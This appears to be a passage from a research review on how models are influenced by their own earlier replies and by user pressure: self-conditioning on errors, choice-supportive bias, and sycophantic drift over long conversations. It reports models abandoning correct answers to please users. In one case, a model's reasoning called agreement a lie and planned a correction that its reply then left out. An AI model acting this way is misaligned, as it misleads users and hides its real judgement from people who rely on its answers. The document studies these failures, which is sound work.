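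The effect also depends on the role the model is given. One Qwen3 model had positive values for 12% of the pairs when told to answer as a member of the public taking a survey, and for 81% when told to answer as a helpful assistant. A different idea of who was writing evidently changed how the model used the same earlier answer. The experiment tested inserted opinions and facts, not mistakes, so it can't show whether errors become more common.

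### Whether it matters that the words are the model's own

If a model treats the conversation history simply as evidence about who wrote it, the label on each message (user or assistant) should affect the model's response as well as the words. A mistake in an assistant message is evidence about the assistant, while the same mistake in a user's message may be something to correct. Testing this requires putting the same text under different labels.

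In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 25 open models 150 short, neutral descriptions, presenting each as a message from the assistant, the user or the system (the part of the input that holds a developer's instructions). In 13 models, the internal activations for the user and system versions were closer to each other than either was to those for the assistant version. Seven of those 13 could also identify their own messages. In these seven, changing the label from assistant to user or system typically altered the next-token predictions about five times as much as changing it between user and system did. In the 12 models without the internal distinction, the same change typically had only about half the effect of changing the label between user and system.

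The researchers then replaced the activations of assistant messages with those of the user version, but only along the few directions that carried the distinction. This removed 74–94% of the difference in next-token predictions, so the internal mark influences what these models predict next. The replacement didn't affect accuracy on questions where the source was irrelevant. The models still answered at least 93% correctly when asked for the last number in the message or for an unrelated product.

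The study can't show whether a mistake does more harm when it is labelled as the model's own, because these texts contained no mistakes and the models hadn't written them. It does suggest that the answer may differ between models. Where the label makes little difference, a model's own errors may affect it much as anyone else's would. Training seems to matter, since Qwen3.8-27B had the internal distinction and two earlier models with the same architecture did not.

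*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 models on identical errors, presented either in the model's own output or as outside input. The models often corrected an error in outside input but left the same error alone in their own output. Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and puts it at 64.5% on average. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) notes that all 14 were open models without reasoning training. It recommends reviewing work in a fresh session because of the blind spot, but doesn't measure the blind spot itself.

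Forcing the models to continue with a word that signals a correction reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so they could often fix the error but were unlikely to start doing so. Tsui attributes this to training text in which writers seldom correct themselves. This fits the prediction account well, because it would make a correction an unlikely continuation. The label may not be the whole cause, since a model evaluating someone else's work is already looking for errors, while a model in the middle of its own answer has to interrupt that answer to look for them.

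Lin and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B complete maths problems, of which it normally solved 90.2%, and added a wrong answer that was usually one more than the correct one. Accuracy fell to 33.0% when the wrong answer appeared as the assistant's own finished solution, and to 63.1% when it appeared as a hint from the user. After their training, accuracy was 89.3% with the assistant's solution and 88.3% with the user's hint. Lin and colleagues warn against treating the gap before training as a measure of how much the model trusts itself compared with the user, because the messages also differed in what they said. The user's hint included an instruction to adopt the number only if it was consistent with the problem, which is a reason to check it. The assistant's message presented the work as already done, and the user then asked only for the final answer.

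## The model's own errors compared with the user's suggestions

Like Lin and colleagues' test, *Pigeonholing* compares wrong answers from the assistant with wrong answers from the user, but it covers more models and tasks. In one version of each test, the user asks a question, the assistant answers wrongly, and the user repeats the question without commenting on the answer. In the other, the user asks once and adds a wrong suggestion, such as "I think the correct answer is 12".

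GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attempted 50 programming problems, 43 geometry problems, and 56 yes-or-no questions about controversial claims. For programming and geometry, the wrong answer was usually the model's most common mistake. For the claims, it was the answer the model rarely gave.

In programming, accuracy fell by an average of 36% after the assistant's errors and 45% after the user's. In geometry, it fell by 37% and 39%, respectively. For the claims, the assistant's earlier position had more effect than the user's. Models abandoned their usual position in 28% of replies (the flip rate) when the assistant had supposedly taken the other side before, compared with 18% when the user said they believed the other side and about 3% with neither.

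The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Geometry problems solved (%): no error / assistant's error / user's error | Flip rate on claims (%): no added view / assistant's view / user's view |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 / 16.6 / 17.9 | 1.8 / 20.9 / 19.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6 / 79.3 / 68.6 | 4.1 / 39.5 / 24.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9 / 38.1 / 41.3 | 3.8 / 22.9 / 9.0 |

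The 37% and 39% are relative losses. GPT-4.1, for instance, lost 29 percentage points after the assistant's errors, or 64% of its original score. In percentage points, the average losses were about 20 and 22. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost more after the user's errors, while the other two models lost slightly more after the assistant's. The geometry results cover only 43 problems, which is too few to conclude that either source of error is worse in general.

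### Several errors against one suggestion

The comparison was also uneven because the assistant made the same mistake five times in the programming test and twice in the others, while the user made only one suggestion. Repetition makes the effect stronger. The researchers measured the effect of repetition with three small open models on six sets of multiple-choice questions, using a random wrong option as the error. The table shows average accuracy over the six sets.

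| Model | No error | One assistant error | Five assistant errors | One user error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.0 | 48.1 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.2 | 24.2 | 15.7 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1 | 58.8 | 49.3 | 50.0 |

A single user error lowered accuracy more than a single assistant error in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. Averaged over the three models, one assistant error lowered accuracy by 11 points and one user error by 22, about as much as five assistant errors. In one of the exceptions, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 40.9% to 22.2% after one assistant error but only to 36.4% after one user error.

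If the large models behave similarly, the gap in programming would have been wider with one error from each source. The higher flip rate after the assistant's supposed view might also have shrunk or disappeared, since the assistant had stated that view twice. Both are guesses, because the researchers don't report a one-to-one comparison for the large models.

Repeating the question could also affect the result. People often ask a question again because they didn't like the answer, so the repetition may prompt a model to change its answer. That would make the assistant's errors look less harmful than if the user had moved on. But when a conversation already contains the same question and answer five times, that answer is also a very likely continuation, as the prediction account would suggest. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

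The programming problems were unusual as well, because the researchers chose 50 that each model had failed on its first try. Both versions used the same problems, so this choice doesn't favour either source, but we learn little about problems a model normally solves. Choosing such hard problems can also make small differences look large. If a model solved 25% of them without an error in the context, a 36% loss would leave it at 16% and a 45% loss at about 14%.

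For the claims, the user wrote "I strongly believe" before the answer, while the assistant's earlier turns contained only a letter for yes or no. The 56 claims also cover only 28 issues, with one claim for each side.

### When it is reasonable to follow the user

A user's suggestion may contain information that the model lacks, so some loss of accuracy after a bad suggestion may be a side effect of sensibly taking suggestions into account. The model's own earlier answer usually adds no new information, because it came from knowledge the model still has. An answer that took a thinking model a lot of reasoning is a partial exception if that reasoning is no longer in the context.

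Suppose a model considers answer A 70% likely and answer B 30% likely. A user who is right about such questions 80% of the time suggests B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A becomes

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.37

and the model should switch to B. If the user is right only 60% of the time, A is still 61% likely and the model should keep it.

In *Pigeonholing*'s accuracy tests, the user's suggestion was always wrong, and the model had no information about the user's reliability. The results therefore can't distinguish sycophancy from reasonable trust in a user who happened to be mistaken. It's harder to defend a model becoming more likely to stick to its own answer with each repetition, because repeating an answer adds no evidence that it's correct.

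A wrong answer can lower a model's accuracy whether the user suggests it or the model gave it earlier, even if the user never endorsed it. In small models answering multiple-choice questions, one wrong suggestion from the user usually does more harm than one earlier error by the model. But the results for large models are too mixed, and the conditions too unequal, to show that either source is generally more harmful. Lin and colleagues found that the assistant's error did more harm, which is another reason not to generalise.

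### Copying one answer

When seven open models answered GPQA questions wrongly, they often repeated the wrong answer already in the context. Each question has three wrong options, so about a third of a model's mistakes would match the injected error by chance. After two assistant errors, 45–87% of mistakes matched it, depending on the model, and after ten, 75–99% did. The earlier figure of over 75% therefore holds for all seven models only after ten repetitions. After one user error, the share of matching mistakes ranged from 35%, barely above chance, to 89%.

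The history here repeats one mistake several times, whereas in the running-sum experiment it contained many separate mistakes and the model made new ones. The results show that a model can become more likely to stick to a particular answer, but not that it becomes more likely to make other mistakes.

Models can also copy correct answers. In a small test with five programming problems, the researchers put a working solution that used an unusual method in the context. One problem asks whether a single swap can put three letters in order, and the sample solution listed the answer for every possible arrangement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did this in 50 attempts on its own, but it did so in all 50 after seeing the solution, whether the solution appeared as the model's own work or as the user's suggestion. GPT-4.1 copied the solution in all 50 attempts when it appeared as the user's suggestion, but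 in only one when it appeared as the model's own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not copy it in either case.

For open-ended questions, the repeated replies were ones the models had written themselves. On one collection of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro normally gave an average of 49.4 different replies in 50 attempts. When one of its own replies appeared twice in the history, the average fell to 33.8, and when it appeared five times, to 7.9. When the same kind of reply appeared once as the user's suggestion, the average was 28.1. Copying can therefore make a model's replies less varied even when they contain no error to repeat.

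The researchers conclude that being good at a problem offers little protection against a wrong answer in the context. GPT-4.1's results fit that conclusion, since its accuracy on each geometry problem before the errors correlated only weakly with its accuracy after them (0.13 or 0.22, depending on the source of the errors). But for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.74, so those two models still tended to do best on the problems they had been good at.

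### Training on injected errors

To make models more resistant, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train three small ones on multiple-choice questions with wrong answers already in the context, rewarding only correct answers. They compared these models with others trained the same way but without the injected errors. In tests with errors in the context, the models trained on errors did better, in relative terms, by 43% when the errors were the assistant's and 60% when they were the user's.

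Some of that advantage arises because ordinary training made the model worse. Before any training, Qwen2.5-3B scored 71.6% on school science questions with a user error. Ordinary training reduced this to 14.4%, while training on errors raised it to 91.5%, so most of the 77-point difference between the two methods comes from the harm done by ordinary training. Training on errors also didn't help on every test. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the same model scored 16.9% with three assistant errors in the context, the same as before training, compared with 45.1% without errors. Qwen3-4B improved greatly on questions about social situations but not on the science and knowledge questions.

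The gains were much smaller when the earlier answers were the models' own. Each model attempted each question three times, with its previous attempts in view. By the third attempt on GPQA, Qwen2.5-3B reached 41.9% after training on errors and 40.9% after ordinary training, while Qwen3-4B reached 54.0% and 53.0%. Only Gemma 2 2B gained much, reaching 34.9% compared with 26.8% after ordinary training. On a social-reasoning test, the differences were under 2 points for all three models.

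The researchers say their training helps a model keep using an ability it already has but doesn't help it solve problems that were too hard for it, which seems plausible. However, accuracy rose with every attempt, even in the untrained models, whereas one injected error usually lowered it. The paper doesn't make clear whether a question counted as solved if any attempt was right. If so, the score could never fall, and it wouldn't show whether the models' own mistakes did any harm.

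### Deciding again with the first answer shown or hidden

A fairer test of whether a model trusts itself or an adviser too much needs to measure both the model's initial confidence and the adviser's reliability. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) used both measurements.

In their main experiment, Gemma 3 12B answered questions about the latitudes of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. The researchers then gave it advice that they had made up but attributed to another language model, and asked for a final answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or was neutral, with "xx" in place of an answer. The prompt also gave the adviser's supposed accuracy, from 50% (no better than guessing) to 100%.

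The second prompt either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". A person would remember a covered answer, but a language model has only the context, so the replacement hid the answer from it. The researchers calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options, after adjusting them to better match how often it was right.

The model answered 2,000 questions under each of 36 combinations of display, advice and stated accuracy. It changed 32.5% of its answers when it couldn't see them and 13.1% when it could. With neutral advice, it never changed a visible answer but changed roughly 12% of hidden ones (inferred from the averages). Some of these changes are random variation from asking again.

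Kumaran and colleagues call this tendency choice-supportive bias, after a similar bias in people. Keeping an answer after neutral advice isn't a mistake in itself, because a second guess based on the same knowledge is no more likely to be right than the first. But seeing the answer raised the model's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information about the city. It also made the model more resistant to advice. When the adviser disagreed, the model changed 85.0% of its answers if they were hidden but only 39.2% if they were visible.

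### Giving opposing advice too much weight

The model didn't simply trust itself too much. When its first answer was hidden, it gave far too much weight to disagreement. Let c be its confidence in the first answer and r the adviser's accuracy. After opposing advice, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the first answer is right at

c(1 − r) / [c(1 − r) + (1 − c)r]

This is below one half exactly when c is less than r. An ideal reasoner would therefore switch whenever the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma 3 12B needed much more confidence to keep its answer:

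| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence above which an ideal reasoner keeps its answer | Confidence above which Gemma 3 12B usually kept its hidden answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The model usually followed even the 50% adviser unless its own confidence was above 0.77. The prompt had said that 50% was random chance, so this adviser's advice was worthless.

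On average, opposing advice changed the model's confidence in a hidden answer by 2.58 times as much as it should have, while agreeing advice changed it by 1.1 times as much. When the answer was visible, the ratio for opposing advice was still 2.0 after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing the answer. Two opposite biases can therefore operate in the same conversation, because seeing its own answer makes the model less likely to change it, while criticism lowers its confidence too much. This may explain why the same chatbot can seem obstinate one moment and give in the next.

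The contrast between opposing and agreeing advice is probably smaller than those ratios suggest. Suppose a model with a confidence of 0.8 treats a 70% accurate adviser as 90% accurate. After opposing advice, its confidence falls to 0.31 instead of 0.63, a drop 2.9 times the correct size. After agreeing advice, it rises to 0.97 instead of 0.90, a rise 1.7 times the correct size. The same misjudgement looks worse after disagreement because confidence has more room to fall than to rise. This can't explain the whole contrast, since the measured ratio for agreement was so close to 1. The paper also doesn't explain how it calculated the ratios for advisers with 50% accuracy, where the correct change is zero.

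Kumaran and colleagues suggest that preference training may make models too deferential to criticism. They argue that sycophancy alone doesn't explain their results, because it should also exaggerate the effect of agreement and wouldn't make a model stick to its own answer. But their experiment doesn't show that training caused the deference. When the model's first answer was hidden, the adviser's answer was the only one it could see, and Yao and colleagues found that merely mentioning an option can make a model more likely to choose it. Telling the model in the prompt that it could change its answer may also have encouraged it to do so. And because the advice supposedly came from another model, the experiment measures deference to criticism in general rather than a tendency to please the user.

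### Does the answer have to be the model's own?

To test whether the model was only copying its visible answer, the researchers gave it the easier task of choosing which of two numbers was even, which it could do perfectly. When they replaced its correct answer with the wrong one, the model changed the displayed answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they displayed its real answer.

The model must therefore have looked at the question again in many cases. But it still kept the false answer about a quarter of the time on a task it could do perfectly, so copying may have played a part. Advice could also have contributed, because these rates are averages over all kinds of advice. A wrong answer about even numbers is also much easier to spot than one about the latitude of an unfamiliar town.

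Another possibility was that the model preferred information in the context to knowledge from training. The researchers tested this with 400 fictitious cities, whose latitudes they listed in the prompt. The model changed 17.2% of its answers when it could see them and 33.2% when it couldn't. These rates are close to the main experiment's 13.1% and 32.5%, so the bias doesn't seem to depend on the facts being outside the context. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the bias was weaker here. The main text reports no significant difference in its size, while a figure caption describes it as significantly lower.)

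In the most revealing control, Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. The model then changed 33.2% of the answers it could see and 31.3% of those it could not, so seeing an answer no longer made it more likely to keep it. They conclude that the model has a drive to be consistent with itself, and suggest that it may treat its earlier choice as a stand-in for the evidence behind that choice.

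It's good evidence that attribution matters, but the new prompt also included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown. The original prompt had no such warning about Gemma's own answer. The warning alone could have made the model less likely to keep the answer, regardless of who supplied it. A cleaner test would include the same warning in both prompts. The researchers report this control only for Gemma 3 12B, and Li, Li and colleagues' study of message labels suggests that models differ in how much they distinguish their own messages from those of others.

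### How far the two biases extend

The biases appeared in several other models, although their relative strength varied. For GPT-4o and o1-preview, the researchers made the latitude questions harder so that the models would again be right a little over three-quarters of the time.

| Model | Answers changed after opposing advice (%): hidden / shown | Change in confidence relative to ideal, answer hidden: opposing / agreeing advice |
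|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0 / 39.2 | 2.58 / 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8 / 39.2 | 3.40 / 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9 / 83.8 | 2.44 / 1.08 |
| o1-preview | 81.8 / 36.2 | not measured |

GPT-4o is the exception in the table. With neutral advice, it almost never changed an answer it could see (0.7%, compared with 35.2% of hidden answers). But seeing its answer did little to prevent changes when the adviser disagreed, and it changed 83.8% of visible answers in that case. A model that rarely changes its answers after neutral advice can therefore still change them easily after disagreement. The o1-preview results are less precise because that model answered only 150 questions per condition. A small DeepSeek chat model didn't follow advice sensibly, changing its answer more often after agreement than after disagreement.

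The two biases also apply beyond questions about cities. Kumaran and colleagues built a statistical model that predicts Gemma 3 12B's confidence and changes of mind from its initial confidence, the advice, and whether its answer was visible. They fitted it to factual questions with four options, and it also predicted Gemma's behaviour well on multiple-choice maths problems.

All of these models are now old. In a later version of the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kumaran, Fleming and Markeeva report that both biases occur across diverse models. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* also found signs of choice-supportive bias in experiments with 19 models. It used tasks adapted from studies of people, in which models had to recall or evaluate options after choosing between them. Its results make the general tendency more credible, but it didn't repeat the test with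 hidden answers and opposing advice.

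## How the effect imitates or hides approval-driven drift

In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, seeing its own answer made a model less likely to change it, while criticism made the model revise too much. The model received advice only once, so the researchers could measure the two effects separately. In a long conversation the effects combine, because each reply the model gives under pressure from the user is still in the context when the user pushes again. The measured trend towards the user's view can then be steeper or flatter than any real change in the model's deference.

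### One concession can lead to more

Suppose a user repeats a false claim in every message, and after a few turns the assistant concedes that the user has a point. From then on, the context contains the assistant's own agreement, which makes further agreement more likely. The assistant may keep conceding even if the user's messages affect it no more than they did at the start.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the user applies the same pressure on every turn. The model concedes with a chance of 10% per turn until its first concession, and with a chance of 60% on every turn after that. The chance that it has not conceded before turn t is 0.9^(t−1), so its overall rate of concession at turn t is

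0.1 × 0.9^(t−1) + 0.6 × (1 − 0.9^(t−1)) = 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.9^(t−1)

| Turn | Conversations with no earlier concession | Rate of concession on this turn | Conversations with at least one concession so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 90% | 15% | 19% |
| 5 | 66% | 27% | 41% |
| 10 | 39% | 41% | 65% |

At turn 10, the model still has only a 10% chance of conceding in any conversation where it hasn't already conceded. The whole rise in the rate on each turn comes from its earlier concessions, though someone who saw only that rate might conclude that the model had become four times as sensitive to pressure. The user's pressure still matters because it produced the first concession, so self-conditioning here amplifies sycophancy rather than replacing it. Removing the concessions from the history would bring the rate back to 10%.

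A model with no self-conditioning could produce the same rates if it became slightly more likely to agree each time the user repeated the claim. A rising rate shows that the model gives in more often late in a conversation, but not whether the user or the model's own replies caused the increase.

The last column of the table is even less informative about the cause. It would be the same for a model with a constant 10% chance, so it can't reveal self-conditioning, just as the share of error-free runs in the running-sum task can't.

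### An earlier answer can hide deference

Self-conditioning can also make a model look more resistant than it is. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer after opposing advice far less often when its first answer was visible, so a test that always shows that answer would record only the lower rate.

This effect can hide approval-driven drift when developers compare two versions of a model. Suppose an update raises the rate at which the model gives in to users from 50% to 80% when its first answer is hidden, but also makes it stick more firmly to visible answers, so the rate with a visible answer stays at 30%. An ordinary test, in which the model answers and the user then objects, would show no change. The increase would appear only when a user stated a view in the first message, or when the software had dropped the model's first answer to save space.

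*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) uses a design that could reveal such a difference in models that handle images as well as text. It keeps only questions that a model answers correctly without pressure. In one setting, the model gets the question and the pressure in a single message. In the other, it answers first, and the pressure comes in a second message while its answer and reasoning are still in view. But the second message also asks the model to reconsider, which may suggest that the first answer was wrong, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the visible answer.

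A general loss of accuracy can also hide or imitate approval-driven drift. When a question has two possible answers, random replies pull the rate of agreement with the user towards 50%. Suppose the user favours the wrong answer, and a model agrees 20% of the time early on and would agree 80% of the time later. If the long context makes half of its later replies random, the measured later rate is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%, and the trend looks weaker than it is. If the model's deference had stayed at 20%, the same random replies would have raised the rate to 35%, and the model would seem to be drifting towards the user.

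### Up to 25 turns of disagreement

The longest pressure test described here, from *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), is a good place to apply these distinctions. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who was sure of a false belief and never gave it up. Claude read each of the tested model's replies, picked one of 24 tactics (such as appeals to common knowledge or emotion) and wrote a one-sentence challenge. The conversation lasted up to 25 turns.

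The prompts were 100 questions that assume something false and 100 requests for advice that assume a stereotype. In one conversation, the simulated user believes that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the lights detect metal electromagnetically and held that position firmly at turn 9, but gave in at turn 12.

Another copy of Claude Sonnet 5 scored how firmly each reply held the correct position, from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant collapse, which required the model to assert the false belief in its own voice as a general truth. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 88 of 100 sampled replies. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which each of the four commercial models had collapsed by a given turn.

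| Model | False assumptions: by turn 5 / 10 / 25 | Stereotypes: by turn 5 / 10 / 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 / 93 / 97 | 41 / 54 / 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 / 76 / 92 | 30 / 46 / 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 / 62 / 74 | 9 / 15 / 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 / 45 / 65 | 0 / 10 / 20 |

Tang and colleagues correctly conclude that short tests underestimate how often models give in under sustained pressure, which matters to anyone who relies on a model in a long argument. But their reported rates are cumulative and would rise with more challenges even if every challenge were equally effective.

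We can estimate the effect of each challenge more closely by calculating what share of the conversations that had not yet collapsed did so in the next few turns. The figures below combine the four models and are calculated from the published rates. They leave out the 19 conversations in which a model never gave the correct answer to begin with, which the published rates count as collapses at turn 1.

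| Turns | False assumptions: share of surviving conversations that collapsed | Stereotypes: share of surviving conversations that collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | 39% | 20% |
| 6–10 | 47% | 14% |
| 11–15 | 23% | 4% |
| 16–20 | 14% | 5% |
| 21–25 | 13% | 3% |

The first row covers four challenges, and each of the others covers five. For false assumptions, the chance of collapse is about 12% per challenge in the first two rows and then falls. Taken together, these models did not become easier to move as the argument went on. That doesn't mean they became more resistant, because the questions on which a model gives in easily drop out first and leave the harder cases. The same sorting could hide a real increase in sensitivity. Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception on false assumptions, with 48% of its conversations collapsing in turns 2–5 and 86% of the remaining ones in turns 6–10. Some effect built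 up in that model's conversations, but the rates can't show whether it came from the user's arguments or the model's own partial concessions.

Each conversation stopped at the first collapse, so the models can't have collapsed by imitating an earlier collapse. They may still have imitated their own partial concessions, since replies that scored 1 to 3 stayed in the history. But Tang and colleagues found that drops in the score did not reliably predict a later collapse, which suggests that partial concessions weren't a major cause. The models' earlier correct replies also stayed in the history and may have helped them resist.

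Tang and colleagues make two arguments for reading the collapses as sycophancy. First, the user's behaviour made a large difference. With DeepSeek V4 Pro and the false assumptions, replacing the adaptive user with a fixed script of four objections cut collapses by turn 5 from 50% to 20%. When a weaker model played the user, collapses by turn 25 fell from 92% to 75%. Conversation length can't explain these differences, because each comparison used the same number of turns. But different challenges also lead the model to give different replies, and those replies may have caused part of the effect.

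Their second argument is based on the reasoning some models write before answering. In 50–89% of the collapses they analysed, depending on the model and question type, the reasoning still contained the correct position when the model asserted the false one. At turn 12 of the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply omitted the note. The researchers take this pattern as evidence that the models chose to please the user.

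This evidence counts against forgetting as the main cause. The true share is probably higher, because the counts for some models appear to include conversations where the model never stated the correct answer. The same evidence is weaker against self-conditioning. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, some models correctly judged a draft to be wrong, yet seeing it still made them do worse, so a model can have the right answer and still be misled by its context. Reasoning that explicitly mentions satisfying the user would be stronger evidence than reasoning that merely contains the correct fact.

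The score dropped after 44.3% of the simulated user's appeals to emotion, compared with 21.6% of its plain objections. An appeal to emotion adds no evidence about traffic lights, so this difference fits an explanation based on approval. But the simulated user chose its own tactics, and it may have turned to emotion when the model was already weakening.

### Failures after the first reply

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, studied shorter and more ordinary conversations, with five user messages and five replies. A simulated user follows a plan for a situation, such as wanting a complaint about a colleague who missed a deadline, and adapts it to the assistant's replies. A judge model reads the whole conversation and scores sycophancy separately from warmth, so an assistant isn't marked down for sympathising with an upset user. The scoring rules also distinguish giving in to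 insistence from changing a view because of new evidence.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 390 conversations designed to test sycophancy. Failure rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of the failures the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, as did 99% of the most severe ones. The researchers conclude that sycophancy builds over turns.

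If failures were spread evenly over the five replies, 80% would come after the first, so the 94% is less striking than it sounds. Also, the most commonly broken rule forbids abandoning a supported position under pressure, and a model can't break it before it has taken a position. If half of all failures were violations of this rule and the rest were spread evenly over the five replies, 90% would come after the first.

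The simulated users also follow plans that add arguments and pressure as the conversation continues. Later failures may therefore reflect a more insistent user, a model that follows its own earlier concessions, or simply more opportunities to fail. The figure shows that testing only first replies would miss most of these failures, but not that the same pressure has more effect later in the conversation.

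Changing the instructions gave the researchers' reading some support. When they told the models to put accuracy first, the failure rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra. The models could evidently hold their positions in conversations of this length. But the instruction applied from the first turn, so it may have worked by preventing the first concession, which would also have kept that concession out of the conversation history. Adding the instruction only after a model had given in would be a more informative test. The accuracy instruction also made Gemini 3.8 Flash more likely to ignore or misrepresent the user's feelings, which it did in 41.8% of the conversations designed to test for that, up from 5.5%.

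### Judging every turn of an argument

Unlike these two studies, *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) included a user without a preference. It tested 13 models in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, from abortion and the death penalty to the shape of the Earth. For each topic, one simulated user agreed with a claim, one disagreed, and one was undecided. In each five-turn conversation, the user either asked for the model's opinion with growing insistence or argued about the topic without asking for it.

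The researchers called a model sycophantic on a topic if it sided with the agreeing user in one conversation and the disagreeing user in the other, which a model with a firm opinion can't do. The median sycophancy rate across models was 50.0% when users asked for an opinion and 78.9% when they argued. Two models had much lower rates when users argued, 7.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 23.7% for Kimi K2.

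Those rates depend only on the final reply. To follow changes within conversations, the researchers had a judge model classify every reply in a sample of 300 conversations. The verdict stayed the same throughout in only 31.5% of the 289 usable conversations. Where the user had taken a side, 44.0% of conversations began with a reply that didn't match the user's position and ended with one that did. The share of replies that matched the user's side rose from 22% at the first turn to 71% at the last when users asked for an opinion, and from 41% to 78% when they argued.

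Nogueira and colleagues explain the two curves by how the models first respond. A model asked for its opinion usually starts by claiming not to have one and gradually gives in, whereas a model faced with an argument often concedes at once, so its position can change less afterwards. They describe the gradual change as resistance that wears away under pressure from the user.

However, the models also became more likely to take a side when the user was undecided. When an undecided user asked for an opinion, the share of replies that took a side reached 96% by turn 4. When an undecided user explored the arguments instead, that share began at 8% and caught up only at the last turn. So part of the rise in replies that match the user's view comes from models becoming more willing to take any side.

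By a rough calculation, only about 23 points of the 71% matching rate at the end of the direct conversations are clearly due to the user's side. A model that took a fixed side on every topic, whatever the user thought, would match one of the two opinionated users and oppose the other, so its matching rate would be 50%. If it took a side in only 96% of conversations, the rate would be 48%, which is 23 points below 71%.

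In the arguments, the corresponding gap was about 37 points at the first turn (41% minus half of 8%) and perhaps 30 at the last. By this measure, the user's side had a large effect from the start, and it didn't grow. The calculation assumes that models are as likely to take a side with an undecided user as with an opinionated one, which may not be true.

The condition with an undecided user doesn't isolate self-conditioning either, because that user still pressed for an answer. The models may have taken sides because of that pressure, their own earlier replies, or both. All the users also responded to what the model had just written, so a concession could change the user's next challenge as well as the model's next reply.

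The researchers also compared topics on which a model had stayed neutral with the undecided user to topics on which it had taken a side. When Claude Opus 4.6 played the user, it persuaded the model in 83.6% of conversations about the neutral topics and in 71.0% of those where it argued against the model's position. With a much weaker model as the user, the figures were 77.3% and 58.6%. The difference probably comes from a leaning the model already had. It resembles the effect of a visible earlier answer, but the model had stated its position in a separate conversation, so that answer wasn't in the context. Some of the apparent changes are also random, since two runs with identical settings gave the same verdict only 79.1% of the time.

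### Carryover from the previous reply

The ten-turn example depends on how much one concession raises the chance of the next. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this for hallucination (here, any wrong answer to a factual question), refusal and sycophancy. They gave three open models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B, a series of separate questions in one conversation, with similar questions next to each other. They compared how often a behaviour appeared after a reply that showed it and after a reply that didn't.

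In one of the two sycophancy tests, the user claims expertise in every message and confidently gives a wrong answer. The models agreed with the wrong answer 25% of the time if they had agreed on the previous question, and 11% of the time if they hadn't. The pressure was nearly constant, as in the invented example, so the 14-point difference is what we would expect if the effect were imitating approval-driven drift. In the other test, an unsure user gives the right answer and invites correction, and the model counts as sycophantic if it doesn't clearly agree.

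The table shows this difference in percentage points for each set of questions. The middle column comes from conversations with shuffled questions, and the last column comes from a test that compared replies to the same question.

| Behaviour and question set | Similar questions in a row | Shuffled questions | Same question (Llama 3.1 8B only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 13 | 0 | 3 |
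| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 57 | 9 | 17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 59 | 4 | 5 |
| Sycophancy, unsure user who is right | 33 | 12 | 20 |
| Sycophancy, confident user who is wrong | 14 | 6 | 13 |

The first column alone doesn't show that one reply affects the next. Suppose half of all conversations are about a hard subject, where a model errs 50% of the time, and half are about an easy one, where it errs 10% of the time. Even if earlier replies have no influence, the model errs 43% of the time after an error and 24% of the time after a correct answer, because an error suggests the subject is hard. This 19-point difference is larger than the ones for hallucination, and shuffling the questions would remove it. Simhi and colleagues interpret the drop after shuffling as evidence that carryover needs a coherent conversation, but the same drop would occur if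 similar questions got similar answers.

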